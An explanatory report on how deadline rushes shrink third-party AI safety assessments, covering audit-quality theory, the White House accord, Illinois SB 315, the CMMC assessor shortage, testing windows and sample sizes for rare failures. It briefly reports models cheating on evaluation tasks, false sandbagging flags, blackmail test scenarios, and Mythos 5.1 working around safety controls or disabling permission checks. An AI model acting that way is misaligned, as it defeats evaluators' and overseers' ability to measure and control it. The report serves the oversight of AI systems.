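# How deadline rushes affect the quality of third-party AI assessments

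## What AI assessors do and what makes an assessment good

In a third-party AI assessment, an assessor from outside the company that develops an AI system examines the system or the company itself. The company is the client and usually chooses and pays the assessor. Developers test their own models, but they also want to sell them, and much of the evidence about a model's safety is in records and internal systems that the public never sees. An assessor with access to that material can give customers, investors and governments a second opinion on the model's safety.

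AI assessors increasingly work to deadlines. A legal deadline comes from a law, a regulator or a public accord, and a release deadline comes from a developer's own launch plan. For example, six companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). A rush happens when a shared deadline brings in more work than qualified assessors can do at their normal depth. Whether a rush makes assessments worse depends on what the work involves and what counts as worse.

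### Testing, auditing and certifying

People often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group. These terms refer to at least three different jobs.

In one kind of assessment, the assessor tests a model by giving it tasks and measuring what it can do, such as help with a cyberattack, or what it tends to do, such as deceive its users. In red-teaming, a variant of this work, testers act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards. Testers are mostly technical researchers, and they work at non-profits such as METR, specialist firms such as Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers use the results to decide whether a model needs stronger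 safeguards before release. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the two government bodies with concrete improvements to its systems.

An auditor examines the company and checks whether it does what its safety policy promises. Most large developers have published such a policy. If the policy restricts who may copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the auditor would want to see the access records and talk to the staff who manage them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide auditing into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation. They found little auditing of company practices as of December 2025. One of the few cases they cite is METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its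 models, and they place the review at the lowest of four levels of assurance. The intended readers of an audit include boards, investors, insurers and regulators.

A certifier compares a product, or a company's system for managing its AI work, with a written standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. Commercial assurance firms do much of this work. Some are accredited, meaning that a recognised body has formally confirmed that they are competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. In the EU, some certification is done by notified bodies, organisations that a member state designates to assess whether products meet EU law. Customers use certificates when choosing a supplier, and some products can't be sold without one. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a recent hybrid from the main US accountants' institute and a company called AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination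 of a firm's controls over data and security, with a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents, with retests every quarter.

The skills do not transfer easily from one job to another. Desai, whose firm sells accredited assurance, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes generating facts (running a test) from analysing evidence (judging whether all the facts together support a claim of safety), and doubts that the same organisation should do both. A company could meet a commitment to "hire an external auditor" with either a test of one model or a review of its paperwork.

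### One engagement from start to finish

An engagement is one assessment job, from agreeing its scope to delivering the report. The testing window is the time between an assessor's first access and the date its findings are due. METR's testing window for OpenAI's GPT-5 was about three weeks. According to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received a first checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model) on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

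Assessors begin by setting the scope of the assessment. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to decide why they are testing, define precisely what they mean to measure, and write down what they are leaving out. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

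At the end of 2025, most assessors had roughly the same access as a paying customer, who can send a model text and read its answers. Developers can give them more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says a version of the model with limited safety training can help, because it shows abilities that refusals would otherwise mask. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes using the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies use them.

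Then the assessor designs the tests, often by choosing among existing ones and checking each for known faults, such as being so easy that every strong model scores near the top, or having questions that leaked into the model's training data. The assessor also sets a protocol for which questions to ask, how to word them and how to score the answers. If software does the scoring, the network recommends comparing a sample of its scores with human judgements. Elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance, is the slow part. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, or with better tools, so an assessor who stops at the first failure may report that the model lacks an ability it has.

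Running the tests takes code and computing power, and assessors need to repeat them because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The results are also hard to interpret. A high score on a hacking exercise could mean that the model can attack real systems or that it is good at puzzles, while a low score could mean that it lacked the ability, refused the task or had a broken tool.

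Because of those ambiguities, assessors follow up anomalies, usually by reading individual transcripts, changing one thing and running the test again. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle but important issues, such as coding errors in the original test, scores that shift with small changes of wording, and unrecognised bias in the marking.

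Colleagues who did not run the tests should then check the draft against the evidence, and after that the client comments on it. The client knows its own system and can correct factual errors, but it can also use its comments to press for softer wording. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through. METR sent them a draft of the public version a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

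The last stage is publication, when the public may get a full report, a paragraph in the developer's own account of the model, or nothing. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes do not name the assessors they used. Audits and certifications go through much the same stages, but interviews and records replace most of the tests.

### Quality as two chances multiplied

Financial auditors have argued for decades about what makes an audit good. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name two definitions as the most cited. One, from 2014, equates better auditing with greater assurance that a company's financial reporting is of high quality. The other comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined quality as the joint probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting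 system" and report it. Her version is the more useful one for studying rushes, because it separates competence from candour. Carried over to AI:

assessment quality = (chance of finding a serious problem that exists) × (chance of reporting it once found)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an assessor normally finds 80% of serious problems and reports 90% of those it finds. Quality, the share of serious problems it both finds and reports, is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If in a rush it finds only 50% and reports 70% of those, quality falls to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Neither factor has halved, but the assessor now reports fewer than half as many problems as before. Strength in one factor also can't make up for weakness in the other, because an assessor that finds half the problems can't report more than half, however honest it is.

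A deadline rush can lower the chance that an assessor finds a problem, the chance that it reports the problem clearly, or both. Shortened tests mainly affect the first, because they leave less time for elicitation, repeat runs and following up odd results. Inexperience does the same, since a newcomer may not recognise an odd result. Capture, an assessor's loss of independence because it depends on the client for fees, access, future work or personal ties, mainly affects the second. A captured assessor sees the problem but leaves it out, or words it so mildly that nobody acts. A client can have this kind of hold without paying cash. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models. Templated reports, whose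 findings or wording come largely from work for other clients, lower both chances, because the assessor looks less closely at this client and the existing text may have no place for what it does find.

The division is not exact. An assessor who runs out of time may drop a worrying result because there was no time to confirm it, which is a failure to report caused by the schedule. The formula also ignores false alarms, so an assessor who raised them with every client would score well. It is still useful for tracking what a given deadline or remedy is likely to change.

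### Why a poor report can pass for a good one

DeAngelo's full definition, quoted in Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986), describes quality as the "market assessed" probability, meaning what buyers and investors believe the chances to be. For AI assessments, that belief can differ greatly from the actual probability.

Readers can't tell from a report that the assessor missed a problem. With the same invented figures, if 300 of 1,000 clients have a serious problem and there are no false alarms, assessors in normal conditions report 216 of those problems and issue 784 clean reports, 84 of them wrong. In the rush they report 105 and issue 895 clean reports, 195 of them wrong. The chance that a company with a clean report has a serious problem doubles, from about 11% to about 22%, even though the industry seems safer to anyone who counts clean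 reports.

Economists call something a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it, and Aobdia writes that an audit fits the description. An AI assessment fits it at least as well, because to judge its quality, readers would need to know how the assessor did the work. Much of that is private, some of it for good reason. UK AISI points to a paper by its Canadian counterpart that favours as much openness as possible but advises evaluators to withhold details of weapons-related tests and of successful attacks on safeguards. Contracts are usually confidential too. Buck writes that the result is commonly a report that amounts to "based on private facts, things look ok", which readers cannot check.

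Fuller disclosure would help with the first factor. OpenAI now says assessments should disclose the version tested, the tools the model had, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. With this information, readers could at least spot a superficial test. Disclosure would help much less with the second factor, because readers can't tell from a list of methods whether the assessor left out a finding.

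Financial auditors have been trying to measure the quality of their work for far longer, and their measures still give conflicting results. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) judged the accuracy of US audit opinions "extraordinarily high", because material misstatements in audited accounts are rare. The head of the US audit regulator called a 46% deficiency rate in her agency's inspections unacceptable. Both can be right, since most companies' accounts may be sound even when auditors check them poorly. AI assessment has no comparable record of accuracy or of inspection results, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still proposing that someone create an inspector of AI auditors.

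Buyers who cannot see the quality of an assessment rely on what they can see, such as the assessor's name and price. Simunic and Stein describe an argument that an auditor's credibility has to rest on something observable, such as its name, because the details of the examination stay undisclosed. But many AI assessors are too new for their names to carry much information, and choosing on price favours whoever does the least work. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a working auditor warns of careful auditors "being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. Desai writes that two developers could fulfil the same White House commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. Both have an obvious interest in saying so, but the accord's terms support them. It does not define who qualifies as an assessor, and Stan notes that there is no deadline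 for the auditors to finish. Anyone can check whether a company had signed a contract by 31 December, but checking whether the work was good would take another assessor with the same access and more time.

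## How deadlines bring more demand than assessors can meet

The White House accord is one of several sources of deadlines for AI assessors. Some deadlines require a signed contract, while others require a finished assessment or a published report. How much trouble a deadline causes also depends on who is available to do the work.

### The calendar

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

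The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, leaving themselves four weeks to hire an auditor. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuing work than a single report. Stan lists the other commitments. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls follow on 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on time may start work before there are standards to check against. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. If a board wants the auditor's findings for that review, the auditor will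 have about a month to produce them, though the accord sets no date for finishing the work.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), each developer must engage an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier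 models (the most capable ones), and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the penalty for failing to get the audit done at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Similar laws in California and New York make developers describe how they use outside assessors, but don't require an audit.

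The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Both dates are later than first planned, mainly because technical standards were not ready. Most developers of stand-alone systems are allowed to assess their own systems, so demand for notified bodies, the EU's designated third-party assessors, will probably come mostly from developers of AI in those products.

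| Date | Source | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | White House accord | Companies hire an external auditor, form a safety team and announce a roadmap for controls |
| 31 January 2027 | White House accord | Companies have minimum control standards in place and aim to hold a board review |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | Stand-alone high-risk systems meet the rules |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit duty begins for large frontier developers |
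| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | High-risk AI in regulated products meets the rules |

### Hiring, finishing, filing and releasing

A deadline for hiring an auditor puts time pressure on the contract negotiations. The company and the auditor have a few weeks to agree on scope, access, confidentiality and publication, and the company may have to hire whichever auditor is available. Once they have signed, the auditor can in principle take as long as it needs, but an auditor that signs several contracts in December may find in January that it can't staff them all.

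When an assessment must be finished by a set date, time spent negotiating the contract or waiting for access leaves less time for testing. The EU dates work this way for products that need a notified body, because a manufacturer must complete the assessment before it can lawfully sell the product.

A filing date mostly reduces the time for the last stages, such as internal review, the client's comments and redaction. Illinois gives developers 30 days from receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted report to two state offices. This puts only mild pressure on the auditor, since the 30 days start when the auditor delivers the report. A developer that wants more time could also delay the start by repeatedly asking for another draft.

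The 1 January 2028 date in Illinois is closer to a deadline for hiring an auditor, and because the audit is annual, the first reports should follow within a year or so. All the developers that already qualify will start together. The 90-day rule may not spread out the later ones much, because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year. Developers that grow past $500 million will mostly qualify at the turn of a year and have to be audited from about the start of April.

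Developers often set release deadlines in private and can move them without asking anyone. Even a single launch can leave an assessor very little time. If the developer finishes the model late and keeps the launch date, the testing window shrinks by the length of the delay. With GPT-5, for instance, a two-week delay in access would have taken up most of METR's testing window unless OpenAI had moved the launch. When several developers launch in the same month, they compete for the same few assessors and may not know about the clash in advance.

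Legal and release deadlines can also coincide. An auditor in Illinois needs to interview staff and see records, but the staff who can answer its questions may be preparing a launch.

### Two markets for assessors

The market for assessing frontier models has few clients and few assessors. The accord has six signatories, and Illinois's thresholds also limit its audit duty to a small group of companies. Frontier assessors have no common licence, so there is no official count of them. The few established ones share clients. METR alone has used internal models at four of the six signatories.

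Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to limit the pool of qualified auditors significantly in the short term, because candidates may lack a technical background, an auditing background, or the independence the law requires. The firm suggests looking at companies in related fields, such as cybersecurity auditing, that could learn about frontier models before 2028.

Few people could do a whole audit alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team role for role. He argues that a role with no counterpart on the audit team can't be audited. On that view, even excellent machine-learning researchers couldn't audit a developer's security engineering or its work on biological risks by themselves.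 This may be too strict for a narrow test of one ability, but it seems about right for an audit of a whole company. Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and hiring more auditors doesn't give the client's engineers more time to meet with them.

Demand for assessors is also growing beyond what the law requires. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company for an extended period with access close to an employee's. This could produce much better evidence than a short visit, but it would also make those evaluators unavailable for other assessments for months at a time.

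The frontier market is too small for averages to be very informative. If five teams can carry out a full audit and six companies want one in January, one company has to wait, share a team or hire someone less qualified. A sixth team would end the shortage, but it would get much worse if one of the five left to work for a developer.

The mass market consists of ordinary companies that want a certificate for an AI product or for the way they manage AI, because a customer or a law requires it. It has far more clients, and their systems are usually easier to assess. Commercial firms can train staff on a written standard and assign them to many similar jobs. The two markets still overlap, since a firm that has learned to audit AI controls could sell its auditors' time in either, and the EU's first date and the start of the Illinois duty are 30 days apart.

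### A worked example

Suppose, hypothetically, that 120 companies need a certificate and each assessment takes 400 hours, for a total of 48,000 hours. If all the qualified assessors together can supply 3,000 hours a week, equivalent to roughly 75 people working full time, they need 16 weeks to finish.

The same assessors have enough time over the year as a whole. In 50 working weeks they could assess 375 companies at full depth. If the 120 clients came forward at an even pace over the 16 weeks before the deadline, seven or eight a week, nearly all of them could get a full assessment on time. But if they all arrive 8 weeks before the deadline, the assessors have 24,000 hours, half of what the clients need. Either 60 companies get a full assessment and 60 miss the deadline, or all 120 get 200 hours each.

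The pressure has four outlets.

Assessors keep to 400 hours and queue clients in order, so the last client gets its certificate 8 weeks late. Queueing protects the quality of the work, but a company that can't sell its product without a certificate will try hard to avoid the back half of the queue.

Assessors can respond to excess demand by charging more, which gives the early places to the companies that can pay. Some of the extra money pays for staff overtime. If everyone works 20% longer, the assessors can assess 72 companies instead of 60. Beyond that, higher prices mainly determine which companies wait, and small companies are likely to wait longest. Higher prices have even less effect in the frontier market, where METR, for example, takes no payment for its assessments.

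An assessor with too many clients can shorten every job, for example from 400 hours to 200. This can cut the time spent examining the system by more than half, because some of the other work doesn't shrink. If agreeing the scope, setting up access and writing the report take 100 hours however long the job is, the time left for examining the system falls by two-thirds, from 300 hours to 100.

**New entrants.** To meet the deadline with full-depth assessments, the industry would need another 75 trained assessors on the first day. Suppose it recruits 75 people who need four weeks of training, and the existing assessors spend a fifth of their time teaching them during those weeks. The recruits add 12,000 hours in the second month, and teaching them takes 2,400 hours from the existing assessors. The total is then 33,600 hours, enough for 84 companies if an hour from a recruit is worth as much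 as an hour from someone with years of experience.

| Response | Companies finished by the date | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|
| Full depth, with a queue | 60 | 400 |
| Everyone served on time | 120 | 200 |
| Full depth, with 20% overtime | 72 | 400 |
| Full depth, with 75 recruits | 84 | 400 |

The example understates the shortage because it treats all hours as interchangeable. If each job needs 20 hours from a specialist in testing AI agents, and the assessors together have 60 specialist hours a week, the specialist work alone takes 40 weeks. In 8 weeks the specialists can serve 24 clients. The other 96 get an assessment without a specialist or no assessment at all, and hiring more generalists would not change that.

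In practice, assessors would probably use all four outlets at once, but some are easier for outsiders to notice than others. A company knows when it is in a queue or paying more, and will complain. A shorter assessment pleases the client, who gets the certificate on time, and the people who rely on the certificate usually can't tell how many hours went into it. Where a law makes lateness expensive but doesn't set a minimum depth, I would therefore expect assessors to handle much of the extra demand by shortening assessments.

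### What happened to CMMC

The US defence department has tried something similar with cybersecurity, on a far larger scale. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information. In the first phase, from November 2025, contractors could assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, those handling sensitive defence information were to need an outside assessor to check them against 110 security requirements. Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, reports that roughly 80,000 companies were expected to need this outside assessment.

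Unlike frontier AI, CMMC has an accreditation body that authorises assessors, so they can be counted. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, lists 92 authorised assessor organisations and 633 certified individual assessors in December 2025. Another 14 organisations had passed the government's security check and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting for the check. By May 2026 there were 103 authorised organisations, according to Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026). One executive, whose own firm isn't an authorised assessor, told Host that only about 1% of the companies that needed the certificate had it, based on a total of 100,000 companies.

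There were 80,000 companies and 633 assessors, or about 126 companies per assessor. Certificates last three years, so if demand were spread evenly, each assessor would have had to handle about 42 companies a year. The number would be higher in practice because assessors work in teams. The comparison overstates initial demand, because the department was phasing the requirement into contracts and a company needed a certificate only when it won a contract that required one. Even so, a net gain of 11 assessor organisations in about five months was far too small. Experts told Host that the programme needed thousands of these organisations, and described long waits and high costs.

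New assessors couldn't start quickly, partly because the department had set entry requirements to protect quality. An organisation had to pass a government assessment of its own security before it could assess anyone else. A lead assessor needed at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing. These requirements are sensible, but nobody can meet them within a few months of noticing a queue.

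The department had no written plan for what it would do if there were too few assessors. Its officials told GAO that such factors were outside their control, and that leaders could waive the requirement if it caused serious problems. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and, if common enough, could defeat the programme's purpose.

On 13 July 2026, about four months before the November deadline, the department suspended the outside assessments. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Department of War, the department's new name, 2026) quotes its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying there weren't enough assessors to do all the evaluations by then. But *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) gave the official reason as cost and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses. A security specialist quoted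 by Poireault said instead that too few contractors were ready. In an October 2025 survey, only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared. Unprepared clients make a rush worse because they put off booking an assessor until the last few months.

The November phase therefore did not take effect. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that the department told officials to remove the outside certification requirement from solicitations and existing contracts. Contractors still had to meet the security rules, but the department would rely on self-assessments and some government-led checks. Its request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's reform task force had outlined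 short- and medium-term steps by late October.

CMMC is good evidence that a regulator can set a deadline without enough assessors to meet it. It is much weaker evidence about how a rush affects quality, because the department cancelled the deadline before demand for assessments peaked.

### The case for setting a date anyway

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argue that governments should require outside assessments without waiting until there are enough assessors, because new organisations need some certainty about demand before they enter the market. They expected a requirement to expand capacity and bring down costs, so they wanted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to require outside assessments by default. They point out that the EU already makes very large online platforms undergo outside scrutiny every year, even though assessors in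 that field were new as well.

They would exempt a developer that searches for four weeks and finds no qualified assessor. In the worked example, this would let many of the 60 companies at the back of the queue go without an assessment, whereas without the exemption all 120 might get a thin one. One advantage is that a regulator can count exemptions more easily than missing assessment hours. But a search is most likely to fail during a rush, so a developer that would rather avoid scrutiny could wait until then to start looking.

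CMMC gives the argument some support. Without the planned requirement, about a hundred organisations probably would not have gone through a government security check to offer this certificate. The suspension then took away much of the business they had prepared for, and future assessors may wait for more than an announcement before investing.

A market for assessments can form without a binding date. METR was testing frontier models for developers before any US law required an outside audit. Demand for CMMC certificates also continued after the deadline was paused. In a survey by Redspin, most defence companies that responded were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. However, Redspin sells CMMC assessments, and many of those companies had been preparing for years and may expect the requirement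 to return. Voluntary demand seems able to support a few specialists and keep an existing market going for a while, but it seems less likely to pay for training hundreds of new assessors.

New assessors need enough notice and some confidence that the date will hold. The accord's four weeks are too short to train anyone. Illinois gives about 18 months, and its legislature backed the bill by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws of this kind, and the Illinois law lets developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead if the state approves one. A firm deciding in 2026 whether to hire auditors for 2028 has to consider that the demand might never come.

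## What is left out when an AI model is tested in less time

An assessor with too little time will usually still run its standard tests on a model and report the scores. It cuts the slower work around those tests instead.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests, adapt old ones, build custom tools around the model or rerun tests that failed. It says evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. These claims are based on published evaluations and discussions with experts. Stronger evidence would come from giving equally skilled teams the same model for different lengths of time and comparing what they found.

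### The work that shrinks

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, gives some idea of how much each step of an evaluation matters. METR measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The main estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to almost 6 hours.

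That estimate depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps during a long task. METR got 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. It couldn't complete an exact comparison during the assessment, so the gap is approximate. Still, a team with time to try only Codex might have underestimated the model's ability by more than half. METR also let the model use up to 32 million tokens (small chunks of text) on each attempt, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

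Reading transcripts changed the estimate too. METR had another model scan 385 runs for cheating, and staff then read the 27 runs it flagged and found real cheating in 14. Without this check, METR would have counted those 14 as successes and overstated the model's ability, with an estimate of about 3 hours 48 minutes. Staff also read failed runs by an earlier version and found seven faulty tasks. Removing those tasks raises the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, so skipping this check would have understated the model's ability. Neither error would have changed METR's conclusion that the risk was low, but either could change the conclusion for a model closer to a danger threshold.

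Automated scanning saves a lot of reading, but about half the cheating flags were false alarms. All seven flags for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) were also false alarms. METR examined the model's visible reasoning in only 81 transcripts and hoped to cover all its main tests in future.

Following up an anomaly can take longer than the test that revealed it. Apollo Research received a first version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, before the launch on 5 February. According to miclchen, who quotes Anthropic's account, Apollo expected that the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time and declined to give a formal assessment. This avoided a weakly supported finding but left the public without a formal assessment from Apollo. An assessor whose contract requires a report by a fixed date would find it harder to decline.

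Assessors can also run out of time to retest the final version. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. The next day, it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. It was able to collect most of its published results after the bug notice, probably because it had already set up its tests on the earlier versions. An assessor that received the model on 11 November would have had three days to set up its tests, run them and draft a report.

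Late changes like this seem to be common. In The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the checkpoint, settings and grading are still changing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own tests of the released version.

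Internal review gets whatever time the earlier steps leave, and reviewers can miss mistakes even at a large developer. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected some health-related scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 19 days earlier, because it had misconfigured the tests. It is unclear whether haste caused the error, but a check of the settings is easy to skip when a launch is close.

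### How long assessors have had

Some developers and assessors publish the length of a testing window. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the developers' own accounts of how they tested their models, give windows for METR's work. METR has published others itself. The remaining figures in the table come from miclchen's compilation, which quotes the original documents. Those figures are less certain because an AI model did the research for the compilation and the compiler spot-checked it.

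| Model | Date | Assessor | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week before release, on an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" in METR's report | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
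| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | Anthropic |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days is three weeks. All of the windows are shorter than the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives as an appropriate minimum for most model evaluations.

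The table doesn't establish a trend in testing time, because SecureBio tested models' knowledge of biology while METR mostly tested them on long software tasks. METR's own testing time didn't shrink steadily either. It had a week with GPT-4.5 and two or three weeks with each later model listed.

Two testing periods of the same length can also involve very different work. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on about 170 tasks. For Mythos 5.1, it used just three tasks and benchmarks and relied mainly on other evidence, including 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. This may have been a sensible use of two weeks, but it made METR's conclusion depend more on what the developer supplied. METR called the assessment preliminary.

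Some developers report the hours testers worked instead of the length of the testing period. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. That is about two working weeks for one person or two days for a team of five.

Testers have described larger cuts in testing time than the table shows. In July 2026 some said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios did not name the testers, and nobody can check how many engagements they meant. But many developers have never disclosed how long their outside testers had, and the shortest testing periods may be among those. Sometimes an outside tester gets no time before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*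 reported that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing, although the institute had tested Mythos 5.

The testers also told Axios that they often share a single access point to the model with other testers. The developer limits the number of requests, so the testers quickly hit the cap and can't run large evaluations before the launch. For finding rare failures, this cap can matter as much as the number of days available for testing.

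### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. That sounds rare, but at a million uses a day it would happen about 1,000 times daily. If each run has the same chance *p* of failure and the runs are independent, the chance that an assessor sees at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − 0.999^*n*. An assessor has a 95% chance of seeing it in 3,000 runs and a 26% chance in 300.

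If the assessor sees no failures, the same formula gives the highest plausible failure rate. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Upper bound on the failure rate if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

When an assessor has less time, the number of test runs can fall by a larger proportion than the time does. Suppose an assessor has 20 working days, spends 5 on set-up and can then make up to 200 runs a day, for a total of 3,000. Now suppose it has only 5 days, cuts set-up to 2 and has to share its daily limit equally with another tester. It can make 100 runs a day for 3 days, or 300 in total, which is a tenth as many runs in a quarter of the time.

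Tests of long or complicated behaviour often have few runs. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 10 times in each of three scenarios that gave it an incentive to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die. It saw no bad behaviour, but the upper bound on the rate of such behaviour in each scenario is still about 26%. METR also gave the model two programming projects that would take a person more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. METR did not base its conclusion on these small samples alone.

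Some of the behaviour that worries developers is much rarer than 1 in 1,000. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety controls or switched off permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. Even at a rate of 0.01%, an assessor would need about 30,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Staff use produces that many runs, but it takes time. Anthropic wrote that its evidence on Mythos 5.1's alignment was somewhat weaker than its evidence on Mythos 5 because staff had used the newer model less.

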